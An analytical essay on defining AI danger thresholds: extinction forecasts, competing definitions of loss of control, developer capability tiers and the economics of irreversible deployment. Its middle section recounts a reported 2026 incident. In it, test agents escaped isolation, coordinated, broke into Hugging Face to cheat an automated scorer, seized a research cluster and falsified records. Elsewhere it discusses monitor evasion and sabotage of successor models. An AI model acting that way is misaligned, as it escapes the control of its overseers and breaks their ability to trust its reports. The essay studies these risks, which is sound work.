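In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), the Existential Risk Observatory argues that RAND set the threshold in the wrong place, because people who seize power seldom do so by killing the whole population. In 1940, the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one in 8,000 of the country's inhabitants. On this view, an AI system would need to show enough strength to end resistance, and it might hire people or manipulate them through the media. Once in control, it could cause extinction by any method and at any pace.

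The group also doubted that a system much more intelligent than people would restrict itself to three methods that people had already thought of.

A reader objected that this unfairly changes the question, because RAND had deliberately limited its study to techniques that could kill everyone, and losing control does not make nuclear weapons any more capable of that. The response was that a ruler can order one part of a population to kill another, as past genocides have shown, or have people build new weapons under a false pretext.

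The Rotterdam death toll makes conquest look easier than it was. The Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded and fought its way across the country, and the threat of more bombing worked because that army could carry it out. An AI system would need comparable forces, or people willing to fight for it. The example supports the claim that taking control requires few deaths, but it is weak evidence of how capable an AI system would have to be to do so.

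The objection is stronger on timing. RAND's requirements apply to a system that attacks while people can still fight back, so it needs all four at the start. A system that took control first could keep its human maintainers alive and build their replacements later. It would need persuasion and physical power early, and self-sufficiency perhaps decades afterwards. A developer who wants to prevent extinction would therefore have to stop before a system can take control, even if it could not yet survive without people. That point falls below RAND's four requirements, and how far below depends on how much control people would have to lose and whether they could win it back.

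### How much likelier is catastrophe than extinction?

Forecasts give a rough idea of how far apart the two levels are. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* introduced the results of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts debated and revised their estimates from June to October 2022. The tournament defined "catastrophe" as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and "extinction" as fewer than 5,000 people remaining.

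A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, 80 times Bostrom and Cirkovic's threshold of 10 million. The Global Challenges Foundation uses the same share as its cutoff for a global catastrophe, according to *Extinction of the human species*. Perhaps no recorded event meets this cutoff, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. The Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of humanity, but over decades.

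The table shows the median forecasts for AI as the cause.

| Forecasters | By the year | Catastrophe | Extinction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 100 |
| Superforecasters | 2050 | 0.73% | 0.03% | about 24 |
| Superforecasters | 2100 | 2.13% | 0.38% | about 5.6 |
| AI experts | 2100 | 12% | 3% | 4 |

For 2100, the experts' median forecasts imply that about one AI catastrophe in four would end in extinction. The superforecasters' medians imply between one in five and one in six. The two groups disagreed much more about how likely a catastrophe was than about how often one would kill nearly everyone. These ratios are crude because they divide the median forecast for extinction by the median forecast for catastrophe, and any individual forecaster may not have believed the result.

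The ratios also give values for α, which describes how quickly larger harms become rarer. Extinction kills ten times as many people as a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, so a ratio of 4 gives an α of about 0.6 and a ratio of 5.6 gives about 0.75. The worked example assumes 0.7, which is between these values.

If people tolerated the same probability of extinction as of catastrophe, defining danger as extinction would permit four to six times as much hazard as defining it as catastrophe. If hazard doubled with each generation of models, the extinction limit would then be two to two and a half generations above the catastrophe limit. If people instead tolerated only a tenth of the probability for extinction (β = 1), the extinction limit would be roughly one generation below the catastrophe limit.

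The superforecasters' ratio for 2030, by contrast, is 100, which means an α of 2, so even with β = 1 an extinction definition would permit ten times more hazard. Presumably these forecasters thought that an AI system built before 2030 might contribute to a disaster but could not kill the survivors, while later systems might. Many participants gave reasons like RAND's. They pointed to uncontacted tribes and remote villages, and doubted that an AI system would gain anything by hunting people who posed no threat to it. Others answered that advanced AI could develop technologies nobody has yet thought of.

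The superforecasters' forecasts for nuclear weapons also fit RAND's findings. They put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4 per cent, almost twice the chance they gave an AI catastrophe, but thought nuclear weapons about ten times less likely than AI to cause extinction. They therefore expected only a very small share of nuclear catastrophes to kill everyone.

All of these forecasts date from before ChatGPT's release, and none is conditional on a particular level of AI capability. The ratio for 2030 reflects both how little the superforecasters expected of AI by then and how hard they thought it would be to kill everyone. A developer therefore can't use the table to find the ratio for an existing system.

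The Forecasting Research Institute's newer survey does separate slow from rapid AI progress. If progress is slow and AI is still a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity at 1 per cent by 2050 and 2 per cent by 2100. If AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, the figures are 5 and 10 per cent. The published highlights include no estimate for extinction, so they cannot be used to update the ratio at the top.

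Experts thought an event causing 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 was 12 to 62 times as likely as one killing 800 million people, depending on the pace of progress. If that difference is spread evenly over the range, each tenfold rise in deaths makes an event 1.4 to 1.8 times less likely. In the tournament, forecasters thought human extinction by 2100 was 4 to 6 times less likely than the death of a tenth of humanity, which is also a tenfold difference in deaths. The comparison is loose because the panels and years differ, and the smallest event can qualify through financial damage alone. Still, the steeper drop near extinction is what we would expect if extinction requires abilities that lesser harms do not.

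Researchers and executives often quote estimates of "p(doom)", the probability of an AI catastrophe. These estimates don't help identify the capabilities needed for each level of harm, because people define the term differently. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some mean literal extinction and others include the collapse of civilization.

Estimates of risk can depend more on who is forecasting than on the level of harm. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about it. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports their estimates for an existential catastrophe by 2100, which included a collapse without recovery. The sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent and the concerned group at 20 per cent. The concerned group's estimate was about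 170 times higher, a far larger gap than the four- to sixfold difference between estimates for catastrophe and extinction.

### Do the levels arrive in order?

If AI systems became able to cause small disasters before they could cause large ones, the small ones could serve as warnings. Some forecasters surveyed in 2026 expected this, and thought small disasters would lead governments to impose protections before a tenth of humanity died.

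For misuse, the order is plausible, because a general model that can stand in for a world-class weapons specialist can probably also teach a beginner to make a known weapon. A specialised design program could be an exception. It might help an expert create a new agent but be useless to a novice, who needs help with ordinary laboratory work.

Sabotage by the AI system itself fits the order less well. Anthropic has a threshold for systems with extensive access to sensitive assets and only "moderate capacity" for autonomous action and subterfuge. Such a system, working inside an AI company, might tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety, making a later global catastrophe much more likely. It would not need to understand virology or be able to run a power grid, because its position would make up for much of the ability it lacked. People might not notice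 a problem until a far more capable successor was running.

OpenAI describes a similar connection between cyberattacks and all other risks. If a model with "High" cyber ability could also work for long periods without direction, it might get around the monitoring OpenAI uses to contain it. OpenAI could then lose its ability to track and reduce those other risks.

AI research is the ability most likely to bring several levels of harm close together. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for self-improvement when it helps the company as much as giving every researcher a highly capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would. It reaches "Critical" when it is a superhuman research scientist, or when it cuts the time needed for a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024, for several months in a row. OpenAI's concern at this threshold is that new abilities would appear faster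 than people could find and control the risks, including risks to human control of the system. OpenAI does not attach a death toll to the threshold.

Anthropic warns that automated AI research alone could speed up progress until all the other threats on its list, and more, "develop very quickly". Its threshold for this capability applies if models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at up to about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible main cause.

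Faster research would not remove every obstacle at once. Someone would still have to build the chemical plants, and a system that kills its maintainers would still need machines to replace them. This is the best reason to expect extinction to remain a separate, later step, but it depends on how many capable machines the world has already built for other purposes. Analysts at RAND warn of a possible future in which millions of robots are one software update away from serving a hostile AI. In that future, an update could give a model the last ability it lacked and move it past the extinction threshold without any further training.

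Even if the order holds, the time between levels may become too short to use. OpenAI gives four weeks per generation as an example of its accelerated pace, which implies that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024. If the extinction limit is two generations above the catastrophe limit, as the experts' ratio suggested assuming equal tolerance and doubling hazard, developers would have about 40 weeks between the two limits at the 2024 pace and eight weeks at the accelerated pace.

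## When does a loss of human control count as irreversible?

A developer who wants to stop before an AI system can take control has to define "taking control", which is harder than choosing a number of deaths. People can lose control of a system for an hour and come to no harm. They could also lose it permanently without anyone dying, for example if AI systems ran every government competently, kept everyone fed and ignored all further instructions. Both cases are harmless if measured by deaths, but the second could be an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition.

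Most definitions of loss of control therefore also include how hard it would be to regain control, but they differ on how hard it has to be.

### Three definitions

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers risks from people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Because of the "or", this includes a model that people can switch off at any moment but cannot reliably direct. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) reproduces the full definition, which also lists possible causes, such as deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in the model's goals, but sets no minimum duration for the loss of control.

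The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a much narrower definition, which requires that AI systems be operating outside anyone's control and that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". This includes cases where recovery is possible but extremely costly. The 2025 edition required that there be "no clear path to regaining control", which left it unclear whether such cases would qualify.

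OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU, repeats the Code's wording and widens it. Its definition of loss of control includes a model evading its developer's or a user's controls, as well as autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The framework as a whole is about risks of severe harm, so a model that briefly evaded one user's restriction would presumably matter only as a sign of something worse.

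*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding system that wiped a company's production database after someone had explicitly told it to change nothing. Under the EU wording, this arguably counts as loss of control, since nobody could reliably direct the system. It did not count under the International Report's 2025 wording, because people regained control easily. If developers set the upper limit at the EU definition, some products already on sale would be above it.

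### Degrees of loss

Stix and her colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, responded to this disagreement by dividing loss of control into degrees. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four published definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough to estimate the resulting harm, and four of those ended in human extinction.

They placed the 12 scenarios on two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people the event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm while it unfolds, which they compare to stopping a row of dominoes partway through its fall. It does not measure whether anyone can repair the damage afterwards. A system that deleted a unique archive in a second and then stopped would score low on persistence, even though nobody could restore the archive.

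The result is three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. Its upper boundary is about $1.4 billion, an American government threshold for a cyberattack of national importance, adjusted for inflation.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage or suffering. People can contain it, but with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is maximally severe and permanent, as human extinction would be.

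Bounded loss of control starts at a fairly low level of harm. Based on cost alone, an AI-driven repeat of NotPetya would be well past Deviation, although NotPetya itself reached none of the four severity levels.

A more important weakness here is that Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for both severity and persistence, because they could not find separate figures for persistence. Every scenario on their chart is therefore rated exactly as persistent as it is severe. A permanent takeover in which nobody died would have no obvious place, since it would be too persistent for Bounded and perhaps too mild for Strict. The researchers say their boundaries are inexact and cost may not be the best measure.

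### The price of getting control back

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates severity from permanence more clearly. He adopts the International Report's definition of loss of control, but treats cases where regaining control is "extremely costly" as a different kind of event from cases where it is "impossible". He expects the outcome to last indefinitely if regaining control is impossible, though that outcome could be a dystopia or a world in which people no longer matter much, rather than extinction.

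A loss of control that is "extremely costly" to reverse could kill more people than an irreversible one, which might kill no one. An AI system would need data centres, networks, electricity, factories and robots to operate worldwide, so governments could contain it by cutting these off. Gruetzemacher's most drastic class of response to a hostile system includes shutting down power and production, and accepting catastrophic collateral damage to prevent something worse. Supply chains and life-support equipment depend on the same infrastructure, so people might regain control but cause a mass-casualty disaster, or even civilizational damage, in the process.

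Responders also couldn't simply turn the power back on. A hostile system might have left dormant copies on other machines, and these could start up again once the network returned. Gruetzemacher therefore wants responders to remove the threat before they lift any containment.

Whether a loss is reversible also depends on what people have built beforehand. If they can shut down power plants by hand, or if robots physically cannot run without a human's cryptographic approval, an otherwise irreversible takeover may instead be very expensive to reverse. Adding such measures could therefore move the same AI model from above the upper limit to below it.

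### OpenAI's three tiers

The definitions describe events, but a developer has to act before those events happen, based on abilities it can test. OpenAI uses three tiers, based on how independently a model can work and how well it can deceive.

A Tier 1 model reliably completes complex, multi-step tasks but performs well below human experts. It deceives only in narrow situations, after heavy prompting. For example, it might deliberately do slightly worse on a test when told to.

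At Tier 2, a model is roughly as good as an expert at long, complex tasks and can reliably avoid detection across a range of evaluation methods. This includes hiding its intentions from people who monitor its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces as it works. One of OpenAI's examples is a model that can hide flaws in software well enough that they survive an expert's review.

A Tier 3 model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and can work alone for long periods. It is stealthy enough that monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out its escape from human control. It could also acquire resources while people were trying to stop it.

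OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except for the risks related to self-improvement, and expects they may change substantially. None of them depends on whether people could regain control. The tiers relate to irreversibility only indirectly, because people cannot undo an escape they have not noticed. A model stealthy enough for Tier 3 might also be able to look like a Tier 1 model during tests, which would make it hard to evaluate.

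### Danger as a lasting rise in probability

Anthropic's threshold for AI systems in sensitive positions applies when such a system could plausibly carry out sabotage, deliberately or inadvertently, that leads to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". The sabotage doesn't have to cause immediate harm. Because the threshold depends on a lasting increase in risk, Anthropic doesn't have to say when human control is lost.

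Suppose, with invented figures, that sabotage raises the chance of a catastrophe that kills ten million people from 1 to 3 per cent. If engineers have a 90 per cent chance of finding and repairing the damage in time, the lasting rise is 0.2 percentage points, or 20,000 expected deaths. If they have a 10 per cent chance, it is 1.8 points, or 180,000 expected deaths. By this measure, a hard-to-notice change to a training program could be worse than an attack that killed thousands. Anthropic doesn't define "substantially" with a figure, so it is unclear whether either rise would be large enough.

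The example also shows why Anthropic adds that irreversible sabotage would generally be unnoticed sabotage. Detection usually allows repair, but not always. If a model copied itself to computers in several countries, its developer might discover this the next morning and still be unable to delete every copy. Engineers might also be able to fix a flaw that went unnoticed for two years by retraining from an older, clean version.

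Nobody can observe a rise in the probability of something that has not happened, so any evidence must be indirect. Investigators could look for traces of tampering, such as altered training data, falsified test results, or copies of a model running where nobody authorised them. These would show that tampering had occurred, but not how much it had increased the risk. To estimate the increase, researchers could train two small successor models, one with the tampered data and one without, and compare how they behave.

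They could also test in advance whether a system can commit sabotage unnoticed. Suppose reviewers catch 95 of every 100 flaws that testers plant in a company's code. A model that tried once would have a 5 per cent chance of escaping notice. If it tried twenty times, at least one flaw would probably get through (the chance is 64 per cent if the attempts are independent). But frequent small attempts are less worrying than a single careful one, because the reviewers would almost certainly catch at least one of them and start looking for more.

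Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that their systems will not carry out such sabotage. At first, showing that a system lacks the ability may be enough. Later, the argument would probably also need strict limits on what each system can access, code review, monitoring, and evidence that the models are not inclined to deceive. Once AI systems do much of the research behind these assessments, Anthropic wants developers to consider that the systems may have manipulated the evidence. A record that shows no sabotage is then much stronger evidence if the systems could not write to it.

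### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the break-in began during internal tests of the models' ability to attack software. OpenAI ran the models with weaker safeguards than its public products have. It had intended the agents, which are separate running copies of a model, to work without internet access or contact with one another.

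About 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. Many had received tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they were looking for a way to cheat. Agents often recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, but a few refused.

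The attack ended without OpenAI's intervention. Many of the agents' runs stopped around the start of 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July. Other agents continued inside OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster. An alert on 19 July led staff to investigate and start stopping the test runs, and a day later they connected the activity to Hugging Face. One team at OpenAI had already seen unauthorised communication in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know the significance of what that team had seen.

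The agents obtained some private data and credentials from Hugging Face. OpenAI reports that the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products. It quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible (the learned numbers that make up the model) and delayed some of its largest training runs.

The definitions give different verdicts on these events.

| Definition | Loss of control? | Reason |
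|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes | OpenAI could not reliably direct the agents, although it could shut them down |
| OpenAI's governance framework | Yes | The agents evaded their developer's controls |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | No | The agents acted outside anyone's control for a time, but stopping them was not extremely costly |
| Stix and colleagues | Probably Deviation | People contained the incident, and the known harm appears far below $1.4 billion |
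| Anthropic's sabotage threshold | No sabotage of the required kind shown | Staff noticed the activity, and there is no public evidence of a lasting rise in risk |

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" showing that loss-of-control incidents are possible. This description is more cautious than OpenAI's own framework, whose wording clearly covers the incident.

The incident does not show that the model had reached Tier 2. OpenAI was not monitoring the agents' written reasoning during these tests. When it later ran its monitors on the records, it found that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. A model that could reliably hide from such monitoring would have left less to find. But about 7 per cent of the roughly 1,300 agent records that METR examined contained false entries about what the agent had done. The false entries METR saw were small tests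 aimed at fooling the automated scorer rather than people. Human investigators rely on the same records, though, and METR could not rule out that it had missed more extensive falsification.

Anthropic's threshold is also about what a system could do, so the table's last row does not show whether a similar system would meet it. Agents that control a research cluster inside an AI company are close to the situation Anthropic describes. METR's investigation did not cover the break-in at OpenAI itself, which matters most for sabotage.

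Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, sees the incident as far more serious than its damage suggests. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, it feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expects agents to be able to maintain a hidden, lasting presence inside an AI company within about six months. They might then recruit newer models, weaken the company's monitoring, and gradually gain control of how it develops AI. Governments and armies might by then depend on the same systems.

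Cotra's judgement is about direction, as Anthropic's threshold is, so a contained incident could still matter. But her "50 per cent" has no unit, and the remaining steps may be harder than the ones already taken. She notes that these agents made little effort to stay hidden from people or to plan for the long term, though she thinks they easily could have if they had been trying to fool investigators. A reader suggested a simpler explanation than rogue agency, which is that the systems were trying very hard to complete their tasks, and communicating and hiding information helped. That would make little difference under Anthropic's threshold, which includes inadvertent sabotage.

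### Losing control without a moment of loss

Investigators could date the first unauthorised message and the final shutdown in the Hugging Face incident, but gradual disempowerment has no comparable events to date. Gruetzemacher, who takes the idea from Kulveit and colleagues (2025), describes people depending on AI for so long that they lose survival skills or control of infrastructure, or can no longer agree to switch the systems off. This does not require any AI system to rebel, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control without AI gaining it.

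For example, if an AI system took over a port's scheduling, the old staff could resume the work in a day during the first year. After five years some would have retired, and after fifteen nobody would remember how to do it by hand, while shops would keep too little stock to survive a month of confusion. Every step would have been voluntary and sensible, and for years the managers could have reversed course, but doing so would have become more disruptive until no one was willing to do it. If the same thing happened in banks, armies and ministries, governments might also need their citizens' work less and have less reason to listen to them.

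None of the definitions covers this case well. Each system may still obey its owner, so it is not outside anyone's control in the International Report's sense. Under the EU wording, people can still shut the systems down, even if doing so would leave a city without food. OpenAI's tiers depend on autonomy and deception, and the port's scheduler might need little of either. Anthropic's threshold requires sabotage. Stix and colleagues leave out human disempowerment because it is so uncertain. A developer could therefore keep every model below the relevant capability threshold and still contribute to the outcome.

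Uncertainty is also the main objection to basing policy on the idea. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses a related possibility, that small losses of individual autonomy could accumulate across economic and political systems until they affect society as a whole. It describes such effects as "highly speculative" and finds that researchers lack methods to detect or measure them. Studies increasingly show people trusting AI output too readily, but it is hard to tell whether this is a temporary adjustment to a new tool or a lasting change.

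A sceptic could add that people can depend on a system without losing control of it. Most people could not live for long without electricity, but they still decide who runs the grid and what it is for. The comparison is weaker if AI systems make or shape the same decisions about AI, because people would then need the systems' help to decide whether to depend on them less.

The lack of measurements is a reason to doubt both any forecast of gradual disempowerment and people's ability to notice it in time. Some of what matters can be measured, though. Researchers have proposed "reliance drills", in which an organisation checks whether its staff depend too heavily on AI. A port could switch off its AI system for a day each year and record how long people take to restore normal service. This would at least show whether recovery was getting slower.

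## How does the limit change if the harm can be undone?

People can undo harm in two senses. Recoverability is whether the world can return to its earlier condition or prospects after the harm, and reversibility is whether people can stop and undo the decision or process that causes it.

Being able to withdraw a model is different from being able to undo the harm it causes. A developer who learns that its model has helped someone make a pathogen can cut off access the same day, but the epidemic will continue. If a published model turns out to be good at writing scam emails, the developer can't take it back, but banks can refund the victims and email providers can improve their filters.

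Reversibility is a matter of degree. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that some effects fade once people stop sustaining them, while others go away only if someone actively reverses them. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) notes that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time doesn't run backward. Nobody can bring back the people who died in the Black Death, but Europe's population and trade did recover. A definition of danger that mentions irreversible harm therefore has to specify whether it means harm to the victims or to their society.

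### Served models and published weights

If a developer keeps a model's weights on its own servers, customers can use the model only through those servers, and the developer can cut them off. If it publishes the weights, anyone can copy them, remove the safeguards by training the model further, and run it on their own machines. The developer cannot recall those copies. The upper limit on the same capability can therefore be lower for a model whose weights are public than for one that the developer serves.

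Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a decision to publish the weights of an existing model can require a new assessment, even though the model has not changed. If the weights will be public, OpenAI also suggests that evaluators train the model further before testing it, as an attacker could.

### The irreversibility effect

The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, worked out how much it is worth to keep a choice open in decisions such as whether to build on wild land. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. If planners leave a forest alone this year, they can still build the road next year, but if they cut it down, they can no longer choose to keep it. The irreversibility effect is the extra value this gives to waiting,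 as long as the planners learn something in the meantime.

Suppose an AI system yields 10 units of benefit a year for ten years. There is a 10 per cent chance that it also does 50 units of harm a year, and after one year everyone will know whether it does. All years count equally.

If the developer can withdraw the system, the first year is worth 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 5 on average. After that, the developer withdraws the system if it is harmful and otherwise collects 10 a year for nine more years, which is worth 0.9 × 90 = 81 on average. Starting now is therefore worth 86. Waiting a year gives up the first year's 5 and is worth 81, so the developer should start now.

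If the developer can't withdraw the system, releasing it now brings an average of 5 a year for ten years, or 50 in total. The developer should wait, because waiting is still worth 81. That value doesn't change because the developer will release the system only if it turns out to be harmless.

The limit is lower if the developer can't withdraw the system, even though the system is equally capable. If the developer can withdraw it, starting now is the better choice as long as the chance of harm is below 20 per cent. If not, the chance has to be below about 2.4 per cent, roughly an eighth as much. If the chance of harm doubled with each generation of models, a developer that publishes weights would reach its limit about three generations before one that only serves its models.

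Henry showed that planners who replace uncertain benefits with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk. In the example, such a planner would value waiting at 45 (nine years at 5 a year) and would release the system immediately because starting is worth 50. The difference between 81 and 45 is the option value, the value of being able to act on what one learns. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, showed that it is formally the same as the value a company gains by being able to postpone building a factory until it knows the price of its product. The effect is less dependable when planners are deciding how much to build rather than whether to build, and later economists found exceptions.

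A developer may also overestimate its ability to withdraw a system. Thieves might copy the weights, or customers might depend on the system so heavily that nobody is willing to switch it off. In the example, starting now is the better choice only if the chance that either happens is below about 14 per cent.

Withdrawing the system also doesn't help if the harm continues without it. If the 50 a year came from a pathogen that was already spreading, shutting down the model would lose its benefits without reducing the harm. Starting now would again be worth 50, just as it would be if the developer had published the weights.

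### If only use reveals the harm

The case for waiting assumes that developers will learn more about the harm even if nobody uses the system. Fisher stresses that postponing a decision has value only if the decision-maker learns in the meantime, and OECD guidance also treats the chance to learn more as a necessary condition for waiting to have value. If the harm can be discovered only by using the system, a developer who waits a year will know no more about it than before.

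The table uses the same figures for both assumptions. Starting now is the best choice when the chance of harm is below the value in the last column.

| How people learn of the harm | Can the developer withdraw the system? | Start now | Wait a year | Limit on the chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With time | Yes | 86 | 81 | 20% |
| With time | No | 50 | 81 | about 2.4% |
| Only through use | Yes | 86 | 77 | about 71% |
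| Only through use | No | 50 | 45 | 20% |

The 71 per cent limit follows from the assumptions, though it looks absurd. If the system has a 50 per cent chance of being harmful, the first year brings an average loss of 15. The later years bring an average gain of 45, because the first year shows whether the system is harmful and the developer keeps it only if it is not.

Gans (2024) argues more generally, in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, that if regulators learn about AI's harms from its use, faster adoption reveals those harms sooner. On this argument, society can be right to adopt a system that it expects to do more harm than good, provided that people can reverse the adoption and the expected loss is not too large.

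That conclusion holds only for harms that people can bear once. If the harm in the first year were 5,000 instead of 50, starting now would be worth 10 − 500 + 81, or −409, even if the developer could easily withdraw the system afterwards. After an extinction, nobody would be left to withdraw it. Gans is mainly concerned with job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, which he compares to the harms people feared from the internet.

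Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume instead that society learns over time whether a technology is harmful. In their model, each sector of the economy can adopt a new technology, but if a disaster reveals that it is harmful, some sectors will be unable to give it up. For example, secondary schools might be unable to remove language models even after it became clear that they harmed learning. Society should therefore adopt the technology gradually and speed up only once it is fairly sure that no disaster is coming. In the meantime, a regulator might ban the technology from the sectors where it could do most harm.

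They also find that faster improvement in a technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. Its potential damage grows with its abilities, and when the eventual gains are very large, the loss from a short delay is small by comparison.

The right assumption depends on the harm. Researchers can run a supervised trial to test whether a model helps novices with laboratory work without releasing it to the public, but they can't easily use such a trial to learn what ten years of AI tutoring does to children. The case for waiting is strongest for help with weapons, because researchers can test for it before release and it could cause deaths, which can't be reversed.

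A gradual rollout can help when only use reveals the harm and customers can't give the system up. Suppose, as in Gans's model, that the chance of noticing harm in the first year equals the share x of customers who have the system. If no harm appears, everyone else gets it too. With the figures above, this plan is worth

45 + 41x − 36x².

The best share is about 57 per cent, which is worth nearly 57, compared with 50 for giving the system to everyone at once.

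A developer can't publish weights to only 57 per cent of the world, but it can serve the model for a year and then publish the weights if nothing goes wrong. In the example, this is worth the full 86, because the developer learns about the danger before taking the irreversible step. But a year of supervised use may not reveal what people could do with the model after removing its safeguards.

### OpenAI's fifth test

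OpenAI uses the possibility of repair to decide which risks to track most closely. To become a "Tracked Category" in its Preparedness Framework, a risk must pass five tests:

1. **Plausible:** someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. **Measurable:** evaluators can test for abilities that closely follow the potential for that harm.
3. **Severe:** the harm could reach OpenAI's severity level.
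4. **Net new:** people could not cause the harm at that scale or cost with existing tools, such as those of 2021.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or it is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

Because of the "or", a harm fails the fifth test only if it is both slow and repairable, so a sudden harm passes even if people could repair it later. Excluding slow, repairable harms is reasonable if people notice them early and withdraw the system before the damage grows.

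The test can also support including a risk. In 2025, OpenAI gave AI self-improvement its own category partly because a rapid, hard-to-track acceleration in AI abilities might be impossible to remedy.

At the same time, OpenAI dropped persuasion, which the framework's first version had covered. It said that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as laws on labelling AI-made content, and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It did not specify which criterion they failed. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would instead restrict the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigate misuse such as covert influence operations.

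The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, concluded that only the fifth test could explain the removal. That is plausible, but persuasion may have failed the third test. OpenAI's explanation refers to its definition of severe harm, and propaganda seldom kills thousands of people traceably. Persuasion may also have failed the second test. An anonymous AI safety researcher who defended the decision told Goldman and Kahn (*OpenAI updated its safety framework*, 2025) that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and more amorphous than help with a weapon or a cyberattack.

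thezvi accepts the purpose of the fifth test, since there is less need to prepare for a harm that people can deal with after it starts. His objection is that persuasion could prevent its own reversal. In the framework's first version, the "Critical" level was a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. Such a model could presumably also convince people that it was not dangerous, and they would then see no reason to withdraw it. Its effects might be slow and, in theory, repairable, yet nobody would try to repair them.

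This is a good objection to the test, but it applies to a model far more persuasive than any OpenAI had in 2025. In the worked example, the objection would matter if the chance that the model could persuade its developer not to withdraw it were above 14 per cent. With ordinary propaganda, people who were not persuaded can still object, and voters can change their minds at the next election.

Other critics worried about the harm AI could do at its current level of ability. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on AI ethics, told Goldman and Kahn that persuasion may be "existentially dangerous" to individuals such as children, or to people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, worried that companies might drop risks from their policies just as their systems came close to posing them.

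OpenAI partly returned to the risk of persuasion in May 2026, when it included "harmful manipulation" in its Frontier Governance Framework, but it has not set any capability tiers for manipulation. OpenAI still thinks that monitoring after release may be the best way to address such risks. That approach means learning through use, and it assumes that people can undo any harm the monitoring finds.

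The fifth test may change. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. In September, OpenAI's post about its newest model, *Path to Astra*, still linked to the 2025 announcement.

### Irreversible harm in European rules

The EU's AI Act uses irreversibility as a criterion for which incidents companies must report. One kind of "serious incident" is a "serious and irreversible disruption" of the management or operation of critical infrastructure. The provider of a high-risk AI system must report such a disruption within two days of learning of it, compared with ten days for a death.

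This clause of the Act is much narrower than OpenAI's fifth test because it joins its conditions with "and" rather than "or". If an AI system blacked out a country for a week and engineers then restored everything, the disruption would be serious but, on a literal reading, not irreversible. OpenAI's test would include it because people would feel the harm at once. The blackout could still count under the Act if it killed someone or seriously damaged property, since those clauses don't require irreversibility.

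The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is less strict about reversibility. It lists several characteristics that can help make a risk systemic, including how fast the harm arrives and whether it is difficult or impossible to reverse. A company following the Code should therefore take a risk more seriously if its effects are hard to reverse, but it can't ignore a risk just because people could repair the damage.

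### Would civilization recover?

The largest disagreement about recoverability is over whether civilization could recover from a collapse. Ord, who counts a collapse as an existential catastrophe only if it is unrecoverable, argues in *The Precipice* that recovery is likely even after enormous losses. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europe's people without ending European civilization. People have built civilizations independently at least seven times. Survivors of a modern collapse would also start with crops, farm animals and the metal in ruined cities, which their ancestors lacked.

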